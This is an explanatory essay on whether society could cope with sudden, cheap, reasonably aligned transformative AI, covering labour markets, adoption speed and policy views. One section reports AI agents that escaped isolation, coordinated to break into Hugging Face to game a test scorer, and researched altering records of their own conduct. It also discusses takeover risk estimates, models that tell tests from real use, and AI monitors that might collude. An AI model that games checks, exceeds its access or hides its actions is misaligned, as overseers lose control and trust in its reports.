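# Could society cope with sudden, cheap transformative AI if the systems were reasonably well aligned?

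## What the question asks

Transformative AI is commonly defined as artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* cites predictions of an effect on that scale within decades. People who study its dangers have put much of their effort into alignment, the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend. The question is whether labour markets, security arrangements and public institutions could cope if that effort mostly succeeded and AI able to do most human work arrived within a few years and was cheap to run.

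### The terms

AI becomes transformative when it keeps the books, files the tax return, answers the auditor's letters and does the equivalent work in most other offices in the country. A better spreadsheet, by comparison, saves an accountant a few hours a week.

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, not how well it does it. If a traveller asks an assistant to cancel a hotel booking, an aligned assistant tries to cancel it but may still cancel a booking for the wrong date by mistake. A misaligned one might report a cancellation it never made, because in training a convincing false report scored as well as a real cancellation.

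A reasonably well aligned system follows legitimate instructions in nearly all cases and pursues no hidden goals, though it still makes errors. For example, a payroll assistant that occasionally misreads a tax code would qualify if it reports the mistakes it finds, but not if it conceals them to protect its rating, even rarely.

The arrival of transformative AI would be sudden if AI went from automating a limited share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it within a few years, which is less time than most laws or careers take to change. For example, AI might only be able to draft letters when a student starts a five-year accountancy training, but be able to run the whole office by the time the student finishes. Nobody knows whether change this fast is coming. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, think progress up to 2030 could plausibly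 plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

"Cheap" means that running the system costs far less than the wage of the person who used to do the task. A shop might, for example, have its customers' letters answered for the price of a phone contract. A low price gives every employer a reason to switch, which speeds up displacement, the loss of workers' jobs or tasks to machines. It also lets more people use the technology for whatever they like. Access is widest for an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, so that anyone with the hardware can run it and the developer cannot withdraw it.

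### Aligned with whom?

The definition of alignment mentions developers and users, who sometimes want different things. If a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's email and the system refuses because its developer trained it to, the system is aligned with its developer but not with its user. Usually, though, developers and users agree, and the larger difference is between what they want and what everyone else wants.

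Suppose the management of an insurance company with 400 employees asks an AI system which work it could take over. The system estimates the savings correctly, warns that two departments handle cases it cannot yet manage, follows employment law and drafts considerate letters to the 200 people who will lose their jobs. It has done what its user asked, and the developer's rules allow it because reorganising a company is legal. If the system had secretly sabotaged the plan in order to save the jobs, it would be less aligned under the definition.

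If one insurer does this, 200 people look for work in an economy that is otherwise hiring. But if most employers in the region do it within the same two years, those 200 compete with tens of thousands of others, while income-tax receipts fall and benefit claims rise. No user intended these effects or mentioned them in instructions to the systems.

The system can't simply be aligned with society at large instead, because there is no single set of instructions from society for it to follow. The dismissed clerk, the shareholder and the policyholder whose premium drops all want different things from the same reorganisation. Parliaments, courts and unions have to decide whose wishes count, however obedient the software is.

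*Alignment is not all you need* goes further and grants, with some irony, that developers have prevented malfunctions and common misuse, solved alignment and secured worldwide agreement to deploy only systems that follow their operators' intentions. It argues that the distribution of power would still be a danger, because whoever controls systems that research and work better than humans in most domains more or less controls the world's capacity to produce things.

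### Three tests of coping

Coping requires less than flourishing. Before turning to how things could go wrong, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists hopes for AI that include the elimination of most cancer, a shorter working week, universal basic income and new ways for citizens to oversee government. A society could achieve none of these and still cope, but it would have to pass three tests.

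For a society to cope, households that lose a wage must still be able to pay the rent, and hospitals, schools, water and power must keep running. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, could drop steeply, and a society would still meet this condition if pensions, benefits or dividends reached those households in time.

To cope, society must avoid catastrophe, meaning an event that kills people on the scale of a great war or pandemic, or leaves a state unable to function. Alignment helps because a well-aligned system refuses illegitimate instructions, such as an order to attack a power grid. But it is not enough to rule out catastrophe, because a user with an open-weight model can train the refusals away. How bad that is depends on the offence–defence balance, which is whether the technology makes attacking easier relative to defending,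 or the reverse.

Society also has to stay able to correct its mistakes. Voters, courts, legislatures and the press must still be able to find out that a policy is failing and get it reversed, and the people in charge must still have some reason to listen to them.

The ability to correct mistakes deserves more weight than incomes or safety, at least for failures short of catastrophe, because it determines whether those failures last. If a quarter of the workforce were unemployed for three years, but voters then threw the government out and its successor repaired the benefit system, the country would have failed on incomes and recovered. If instead a small group owned the AI, paid everybody a comfortable allowance and could not be removed, the country would pass on incomes and safety for as long as the group stayed generous, but nobody would have any means of objecting if the allowance shrank.

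### An earlier version of the question

*The case for AI adaptation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks nearly the same question. It assumes that transformative AI is technically aligned and that those who deploy it mean well. It still predicts an "uncanny valley", a period between the creation of such systems and the fair distribution of what they produce, when there is a risk of mass suffering.

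He took the word "adaptation" from climate policy, where it covers sea walls and drought-resistant crops rather than emissions cuts. He treats the technology's arrival as inevitable, as many people now treat a good deal of warming, and asks what would limit the harm. Societal adaptation has since become a standard term for changes outside the AI system, such as better defences or income support, that reduce the harm a given AI capability causes.

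He worries most about people outside the United States and Western Europe, having spent most of his life in a non-Western country with little international influence. These people had the least to do with building the technology, are furthest from its benefits and have the least protection against disruption. He thinks hundreds of millions of them could suffer, though this figure reflects his fear, not an economic model. He calls his policy proposals tentative.

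Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Workers in countries with low adoption can still lose their jobs when firms abroad automate. A call centre in Manila, for example, can lose its contract because a client in Ohio automated, even if nobody in the Philippines has adopted AI. The Philippines then loses the jobs, while the profits and tax receipts stay in the United States.

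A reader commenting on the post added the question of speed. The commenter argued that going from 20% of tasks automated to 100% would be far less disruptive over fifty years than over three, and that probably no safety net could cope with the three-year case. The commenter wanted researchers to work out the best deployment speed even for AI that is aligned, harmless and proof against misuse. This is an argument for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI is developed or deployed so that other parts of society can adjust.

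### How far the premise holds now

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices to examine the records.

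Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, interpreted the motive differently. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer into passing them anyway. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked. They joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many also researched ways to alter records of their own behaviour.

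This behavior fails the definition of reasonable alignment, although nothing in it resembles a wish to rule the world. Hundreds of agents failed together, in the same direction, and some tried to cover it up. A generous reader could still say that the systems followed instructions "in nearly all cases", because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and those known to have attacked were a small minority. Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of the evidence: they had six days on the premises, OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, and there was so much material that they had to leave a large part of the analysis to AI agents that were themselves often unreliable.

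According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported escapes similar to those at OpenAI, by agents trying to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Testing cannot easily show how deep the problem goes, because Bengio and colleagues find that models now more commonly tell a test from real use.

Paul Christiano draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the text that he and Wiblin published, he argues that current training produces systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He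 thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control.

By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. He sees a high risk of one within three years, and puts the odds at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate of about 10% for the next year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives a higher figure, one in three, for the chance that superintelligence *able* to overthrow a government will exist within a year if development doesn't slow down. Christiano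 says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases supports these numbers, so they are best read as the judgement of one very well-placed person.

His view of the existing fixes bears more directly on the premise. He calls them promising but partial, and Patel reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Time may also be short, since he sees no evidence in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that AI progress will slow in the next four years. Even readers who don't share his estimate of takeover can accept the narrower point that, for the most capable agents on long and difficult tasks, "no hidden goals" is currently an assumption.

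### Why doubters should still care

The well-aligned case is worth asking about even if the chance of a takeover on the fastest path is a coin flip. In the other half of outcomes, people remain in charge, at least at first, but they have a great deal of cheap and capable AI to deal with, and things can still go badly.

The answer also affects how much a government should do besides funding alignment research. If aligned AI would still leave millions without an income, finance ministries need a plan for that even if alignment research succeeds. Most of the problems that would arise with well-aligned systems would also arise with less well-aligned ones. For example, an employer would cut the same jobs whether its AI system was honest or slightly deceptive.

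The assumption is still open to a fair objection, because speed and alignment are not independent. A sudden arrival leaves less time for testing and repair, so the scenario assumes good alignment under the conditions in which it is hardest to get. Christiano's own estimate likewise gets worse with haste. So even if society could cope with sudden, well-aligned AI, that would be a poor reason to hurry.

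### The four views

People who disagree about AI mostly accept the same present-day facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that on jobs and human extinction, optimists and pessimists differ chiefly in their forecasts and in what they think causes what. For example, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will concentrate, whether the labour market will correct itself without policy, and how much stability is worth. On employment, only 869 of 2,358 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, about 37%, directly contradicted each other. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the finding is a useful warning because the four main answers to whether society could cope also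 overlap, and a person can hold two of them at once.

Some people think adoption will be slow enough for society to cope, even if transformative AI arrives suddenly in the laboratory. They point to diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention to everyday use across firms, households and governments, which has its own pace.

Others expect aligned AI to help society adjust, so that institutions would not have to meet the shock with only today's tools. They often favour deferral, which means leaving a problem to be solved later with the help of more capable aligned AI.

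People who fear that too many irreversible decisions would come at once think this help would arrive too late. Even with excellent advice, a government could still have to make binding decisions about weapons, ownership and law before it had tested that advice.

The remaining view is that well-aligned systems can still produce bad collective outcomes, even if each one serves its user faithfully. People who hold this view worry most about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in those areas, without any AI seizing power.

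## The view that adoption will be slow enough

The best-known case for expecting slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy as those did, over decades.

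The argument matters for a sudden arrival because its proponents say adoption will be slow however fast AI methods improve. If they are right, AI could become able to do most office work almost overnight, and a country would still have many years to retrain people, rewrite laws and repair its benefit system.

### Four stages between the laboratory and the office

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into four stages. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion follows, and may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example of each stage: language models, a code editor with AI built in, individuals making simple apps for themselves and, once people have adapted,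 "extreme personalization".

If a laboratory released a model tonight that was better at tax law than the partners of an accountancy firm, somebody would still have to build a product that could read the firm's old files and use the tax authority's website. The partners would then have to decide to buy it, and their insurer, clients and professional body would have to accept returns that no accountant had prepared. A better model would speed up building the product and perhaps the decision to buy it, but it wouldn't make the insurer accept those returns any sooner.

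Even turning a method into a working product can take a long time. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers are paid largely for judgement that is much harder to test. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a car can't safely learn by crashing over and over. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so a product may need a separate period of trial and error in each industry, or even in each firm.

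Many readers embraced the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in August 2025 because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these readers had misunderstood it. The theory predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep rising quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against it. This position is consistent, but it means that only data on AI use can test the theory.

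### Why dangerous uses come last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes have serious consequences. They and other researchers once listed about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

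"AI as Normal Technology" gives an example of why caution in adopting AI is reasonable. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That was an excellent clue in old records, because the doctor had usually prescribed them to treat the sepsis, but it was useless on a live ward, where the tool was supposed to raise the alarm before the doctor did.

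Regulation slows such uses further. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. An accident can also prompt new rules where existing ones have gaps. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American markets introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading.

The *Guide* also cites an American Medical Association survey, which found that most doctors used AI, but this included having it type up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. These figures long predate today's models, so they are better evidence of how professions behave than of what doctors are doing now.

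A more capable system might not make Epic's mistake, but a hospital would still want proof. However capable the system is, that proof would take time to gather, because patients have to fall ill before anyone can see whether they recover.

### What happened with electricity

The historical case behind the theory is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. Electric power came into wide use, but it had little visible effect on productivity statistics until about 1920, nearly forty years later.

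In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, regardless of the order of the work. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. They gained little, because the factory was still laid out around a single source of power.

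The gains from electric power came when factory owners gave machines their own motors and redesigned the whole building around the flow of production. They had to learn new ways of controlling the process and organising the work, which firms could only discover by experiment. Workers got more autonomy, so owners also had to hire and train differently. On this view, an insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot but leaves every form, approval and department in place is like an early factory that attached an electric motor to its old drive shaft.

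The comparison with electrification is weak in places, because electrification required copper wire, new machinery and often new buildings, whereas most offices already have the computers and connections that AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in the *Guide*. They first attributed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but now say they were wrong. People started using the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved, and learned to use it along the way, but a new AI feature reaches everyone on the same day, and everyone immediately has to decide whether to use it. They think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because changing habits and organisations still takes as long as before.

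AI may also spread faster than electricity, which took forty years. If it spread four times as fast, society would have a decade to adjust, which would be difficult but not hopeless. If it spread ten times as fast, society would have four years, which almost anyone would call sudden. So Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that the speed limits on adoption are low, not just that they exist.

### What the adoption figures count

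The headline numbers look bad for the theory. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that people took up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. (Kapoor was one of the report's writers and Narayanan one of its senior advisers, so they know these figures well.)

People who expect slow adoption argue that the number of users is a poor measure of how much a technology is used. One study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, while only 20% had a personal computer three years after it went on sale. But most of the AI users used it rarely. It accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and the study estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The comparison with the computer is also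 uneven, because a computer was expensive and trying a chatbot was free.

The *Guide* makes the same criticism of a popular chart that ends with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. A year later the number had apparently only doubled, because the people who were curious had already signed up. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

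These corrections are fair, but they date from 2024 and 2025. The share of working hours is the right thing to measure, but a figure from August 2024 is too old to show the current share, because models have improved so much in the two years since. The figure for thinking models is already out of date too. Habit had seemed to keep people from using them, but use jumped after a single product change, when GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically.

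Software offers more recent evidence, and it is a hard test for the theory because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulations on its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the job into three parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. AI has nearly eliminated the work of writing code, but the other two parts take almost as much work as before.

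Their main evidence comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who studied 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and publish their code. AI agents led to an eight-fold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases, the finished versions that developers put out for others to use. We would expect this gap if writing code had never been the main constraint. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If the true figure was 23% and agents cut it to zero, the same people would need 77% of their former time for each release and could put out 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as many. This would match the 30% rise, and further improvements in code-writing could not add to it.

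The arithmetic is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Releases vary in size, so a team could ship the same number and put far more into each. Learning to work with agents also takes time, and the factory owners of 1890 would have looked just as unimpressive. Agents may also write a lot of code that nobody needs. In SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from open-source developers who agreed to be logged, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in what the developers saved. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these volunteers may be unusual.

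Revenue is better evidence of adoption than users or lines of code, because customers have paid for the product. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, and people who expect rapid change cite it more readily than any other figure. But it comes both from firms that have rebuilt a department around AI and from firms that have bought licences for everybody and are waiting to see what happens. Forrester, a research firm, asks companies planning supposedly AI-driven layoffs whether they have a tested application ready to do the work. Its analyst J. P. Gownder says that nine times out of ten they don't, and haven't started on one.

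### How cheap is cheap?

Developers usually charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, but an employer cares about the price of a finished piece of work. That price is roughly the combined cost of the tokens used in an attempt and of having a person check it, divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

The price of completed work can fall slowly, or not at all, even when the price of tokens falls steeply. Suppose an attempt at a task uses $2 of tokens, checking it takes $10 of somebody's time, and half of attempts are good enough. Each success then costs $24. If the token price falls by 90%, each success costs $20.40, only 15% less. The cost can even rise if a newer system uses twenty times as many tokens to do the same job.

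A recent experiment shows how much these prices can vary. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they and 15 other researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on tokens the agent used while checking whether Apple had approved it. With slightly better management, the same task might have cost one fortieth as much.

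In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system for $916.92. Tokens were very cheap, at about 35 cents per million, but the task needed 2.6 billion of them. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues doubted that the sum covered the whole cost. The "single prompt" behind the project ran to many thousands of lines, and Google didn't say how many attempts it took to write. The agents had also seemed to cheat in an earlier run. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form computers can run, for about $20,000.

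These are separate tasks, so they can't show a trend. But they do show why an ambitious run can cost more even as tokens get cheaper, because people give cheaper and more capable agents longer jobs. In the question's scenario, AI costs far less than the wage of the person it replaces. For a great deal of work, this is already true of producing the text. For finished work, it depends mostly on how much checking a careful employer still needs, and reliable, well-aligned systems would need less. Good alignment would therefore remove some of the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

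### Agents that install themselves

Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign a factory, AI might be able to reorganise an office. It could read the old files, interview the staff, write the connecting software, draft the new procedures and train people to follow them. If so, better AI would shorten every stage of diffusion, including those the theory assumes do not depend on how capable the AI is.

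Kapoor and Narayanan's own App Store experiment is evidence for this. They were less interested in whether the agent could write code than in whether it could do everything else: sign the app, publish a privacy policy on a web page, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It did all of that with two errors. It could not find some login details it had stored and needed human help, and it made up a phone number for the reviewers. A month before publishing the result, they warned Apple that its reviewers might soon face thousands of automated submissions.

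Their best reply is in the essay on software engineers, where they say the outer layers of the sandwich have held up for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it, so the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones. Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Engineers who supervise agents find it surprisingly demanding, and the developer Simon Willison says it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11am.

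The point about harder decisions holds only while there are decisions that people make better than machines. If AI can do most human work, it can presumably make most of the decisions too, leaving people few harder ones to move on to. Accountability is a more durable reason to keep people involved, because a court can't fine a language model. But it doesn't require many people, since one engineer could sign for work that used to occupy twenty.

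Narayanan and Kapoor seem to see this, because they add that even if the technical barriers disappear, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. Here they are recommending slow diffusion rather than predicting it.

### Competition

Firms might also adopt AI quickly for fear of competitors that do. An old company may need twenty years to rebuild itself around AI, but a new one can start that way and take the old one's customers. Some investors are already trying to speed this up by buying dental practices or accountancy firms and completely rebuilding them with AI engineers on the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this approach and say it is too early to tell whether it is more than hype.

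Proponents of this view think that companies that rush often lose to more careful competitors. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was reportedly the most careful and is now ahead. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But the cause of a car crash, and who is to blame, are obvious. Proponents admit that social media was different, because the harm was hard to trace to any product, rivals felt pressure to copy TikTok, and regulators were slow. A company that answers insurance claims slightly worse, with a tenth of the staff, seems closer to the social media case, since the harm would be hard to trace and its rivals would be under pressure to do the same.

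Firms may also cut jobs before they adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% said they had already made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. They conclude that executives believe the hype, which is probably right. But slow diffusion protects workers only if managers wait until AI is in use before cutting jobs.

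### Why they prefer resilience

If AI's effects come from how people use it, they are best managed at the point of use. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, a system's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They borrow the idea from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compare it with risk analysis, precaution and liability.

Their recommendations include stronger safety nets, a healthy free press, more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. Most of these measures would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Others, such as releasing more open models and spreading regulation over several agencies, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend these, cautiously, and tell governments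 to be ready to change course.

They distrust the alternative of limiting how many people have powerful AI. Knowledge of how to build it is already widespread, better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, and a society that relied on restriction would be unprepared if a model leaked. Restriction also gives fewer people control of the technology, and they worry more about people using AI to gain power than about AI seizing it.

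In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not their calm about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal at all and concluded that it differs from earlier inventions because it can produce risks that even its developers don't foresee. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan separated two arguments that readers had tended to conflate. Slow diffusion is a reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company, retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. To limit misuse, they rely on defenders getting more out of AI than attackers do, and they say the transition won't be smooth by default.

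Even if adoption takes thirty years, the delay would give households and finance ministries time to adapt, but it would give a hospital almost no extra time to secure its network. It may even make the hospital more vulnerable if attackers adopt AI sooner than the hospital does.

### Does this answer the question?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI's capabilities jumped suddenly, the later stages would spread the shock over decades, and society could cope with most of it by fairly ordinary means. But they deny that AI could take over nearly all office work within a few years. They call sudden economic effects of that kind implausible, reject the idea of a "fast takeoff" in AI, and decline to describe what might come after the world they foresee. Their work offers no plan for what to do if AI did take over office work that quickly.

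They have become more explicit that their thesis is conditional. In a footnote to the *Guide*, they admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In the main text they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity, though he also said he wasn't losing sleep over self-improvement. The sudden arrival described in the question is close to being such a discontinuity.

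The best reply in defence of this view is that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI. However many times a system redesigns itself, it still can't grant itself a medical licence, change the law of negligence or shorten a five-year drug trial. People also control these limits, which makes the theory more useful than a forecast. A government worried about a sudden arrival can use it to identify which limits already slow adoption, and as a reason not to remove them in order to win a race.

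The argument for slow adoption is convincing for hospitals, courts and airlines, but less so for call centres and marketing departments, where no law requires a human and mistakes don't kill anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would point to software, which also has few legal barriers and still needs engineers. But it needs them largely because somebody has to decide what the agents should do and check their work. If AI became good enough to do both, little would slow adoption in an ordinary office except managers' habits, and a competitor with lower prices can change those in a few years.

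## The view that aligned AI would help society adjust

If offices switched to AI within a few years, the employment service, the finance ministry and the dismissed clerks' union could use the same systems as the employers. A war or an epidemic uses up the money and skilled people a government needs to deal with it, whereas cheap, aligned AI would add labour, advice and wealth for dealing with the shock it causes. People who hold this view therefore think it is misleading to measure the shock against what institutions can manage today.

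The best-known early statement of this view is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines the five to ten years after the arrival of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs at ten to a hundred times human speed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gave a more recent version in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). Most of the essay is about what could go wrong, but he still thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. Both men work for companies that sell AI, and Amodei admits that such companies can sound like propagandists when they describe its benefits.

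### When more intelligence helps

Amodei starts from the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project held up by something other than a lack of intelligence gains little from more of it. He lists five things that might hold a project up: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, physical laws, and "constraints from humans", such as legal requirements, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.

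He expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them. For example, a laboratory might develop a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slow test on live animals. How much AI helps society adjust therefore depends on which limit delays each kind of help, and for how long.

### Five kinds of help

Small organisations would gain expertise they can't afford now. Barak gives the example of round-the-clock security staff for hospitals and city halls, and the same reasoning applies to a lawyer for a tenants' association or an accountant for a charity. Amodei extends the idea to households, describing an AI whose job is to get each person everything the law entitles them to. A clerk who lost her job in the morning could know by evening which benefits she qualified for and have the forms filled in. But the benefits office would then receive many more claims,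 and would need its own AI to process them and a budget to pay them.

Governments could also write and check policy faster. An AI could draft a new benefit rule in a day, simulate its effects on thousands of typical households and find any that would unintentionally lose money they need for rent. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse expect AI advisers to predict the effects of policies better and to identify those worth repealing. They also point out that officials must be able and willing to use such advice. Politicians could already listen to impartial experts, but they often pick advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or ideology.

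Access is improving, at least in the United States. In April 2025, Vaintrob warned in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the federal government was falling behind the private sector. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had since sped up, but a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of the use.

Barak most favours AI monitors, which would inspect public bodies on behalf of people with the authority to act, because he doesn't want AI systems to leak documents or resist governments on their own judgement. Operators can erase a monitor's memory after an inspection, so they could show it secrets that no human inspector would be allowed to see. An agency also couldn't hide wrongdoing from it by handing over a million pages.

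An AI monitor only helps if it doesn't collude with the systems it watches. Barak thinks current models fail in ways related to the task they were given, so a monitor with different instructions would still report what it found. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but they were working on the same test, so the incident doesn't show whether a monitor would have joined them. If the systems are reasonably well aligned, collusion is a smaller worry than whether the monitor's owner has the right to inspect them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that legislatures often lack both the access and the capacity to check how governments use AI.

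Amodei expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks this suggests that biology lacks talent more than laboratory time, and that AI could make such discoveries ten times as often. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century's progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

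Amodei also disputes that drug trials have to be long, a limit that people who expect slow adoption treat as fixed. Trials take years largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit requires a huge study. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. The COVID-19 vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. He thinks his forecast is compatible with about a year per drug, though a short trial can't reveal harm that takes ten years to appear.

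Better medicine would help most against a catastrophe such as a pandemic, but it would do less for incomes. Amodei thinks longer healthy lives would greatly improve the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, because there would be more people of working age for each retired person. That helps only if employers want to hire healthy older people, and if transformative AI arrives suddenly, they may not want to hire even younger workers.

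Finally, Barak argues that any massive economic impact from AI will come with a massive increase in growth, so a government could expand the safety net and still cut its deficit. How easily it could compensate workers depends on how much output grows compared with how far the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60, and AI then cuts the labour share to 30%. If output rises to 150, workers earn 45 and owners of capital 105, so a transfer of 15 units, or 14% of the owners' income, restores what workers had before. But if output rises only to 110, workers earn 33 and owners 77, and restoring workers' income takes 27 units, or 35% of the owners' income. Compensation would therefore be harder if firms mainly used AI to do the same work with fewer people.

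### Would voters insist on it?

Growth makes redistribution affordable, but it still has to win votes, and Barak thinks it would. He concludes that the "permanent underclass" some fear AI will create, whose labour is worthless and whose children can't rise, couldn't last in a country that remains democratic. He argues that in the United States, few people in either party believe in unrestrained free markets on principle, and that dislike of AI is one of the rare feelings voters on both sides share. If AI hurt most voters economically, the government would have to respond. He adds that the policies would probably be much better if officials prepared them in advance instead of improvising them during a backlash.

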